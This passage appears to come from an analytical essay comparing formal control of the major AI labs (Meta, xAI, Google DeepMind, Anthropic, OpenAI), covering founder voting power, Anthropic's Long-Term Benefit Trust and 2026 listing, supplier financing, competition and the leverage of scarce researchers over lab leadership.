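Altman's return showed that the right to dismiss a leader can give a board little power in practice. The table compares formal control at the main labs. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are from 2025, and those for SpaceX and Anthropic come from 2026 filings.

| Lab | Formal control | Who could remove its head | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | Nobody, against his will | Advertising profits |
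| xAI | Elon Musk has over 85% of the votes in SpaceX, its owner | Nobody, against his will | SpaceX's other businesses and its shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Alphabet's two founders have just over half of the votes there | Alphabet's management or board | Alphabet's profits |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' special share decides the other three seats | A majority of the board | Shareholders, suppliers and customers |
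| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | Private investors and customers |

Musk and Zuckerberg are the only leaders with secure personal control of their companies. Musk held 48.4 percent of SpaceX's shares at the end of June 2026, and most of his shares carry ten votes each, according to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). SpaceX could therefore buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in shares while reducing his voting power by less than one percentage point.

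Demis Hassabis is in the opposite situation. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google refused in 2021. Hassabis may still have wide influence over research, but only as far as Sundar Pichai and Alphabet allow.

Anthropic splits control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the seven founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors through a separate share.

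This gives Amodei less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg has. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

On paper, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but shortly before the listing they did not have the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To dismiss Amodei, the trust would therefore need at least some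 support from the staff, which OpenAI's directors lacked.

OpenAI's foundation has stronger rights over its company than Anthropic's trust does, but it may struggle to use them. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. Directors without staff depend on the company's executives for information, much as the 2023 board depended on Murati's screenshots.

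### Money, computers and researchers

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows that a company can remain heavily dependent on outside money even when outside shareholders have little say. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing. That covers the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year after 30 September, but only 13 percent of the roughly $900 billion it has promised to pay over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

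Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both without general voting rights. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares in the listing. The suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that none of this proves a supplier has used its position to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft's offer helped change the OpenAI board's mind in 2023, even though Microsoft had no vote there.

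Competition constrains Anthropic too, and its founders' protection from shareholders has done little to change that. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

Top AI researchers are scarce, which limits even leaders who can't be voted out. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, yet Yann LeCun left that year to start his own company. A founder with most of the votes can order a change of direction but can't make the best researchers stay for it. Because they can move to a competitor within weeks, they may have more influence over a lab than most of its shareholders.

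Formal control and financial independence therefore give different predictions about which leaders have the widest managerial discretion. Musk and Zuckerberg have the most if it depends on votes, and Zuckerberg and Pichai if it depends on being able to pay for AI from existing profits. Comparing Musk with Pichai is useful because each ranks high on only one of these measures. If votes matter more, xAI's conduct should follow Musk's changes of mind more closely than Google's follows Pichai's. If money matters more, Google should find it easier than xAI to turn down a large contract or hold back a model that its investors and customers want.
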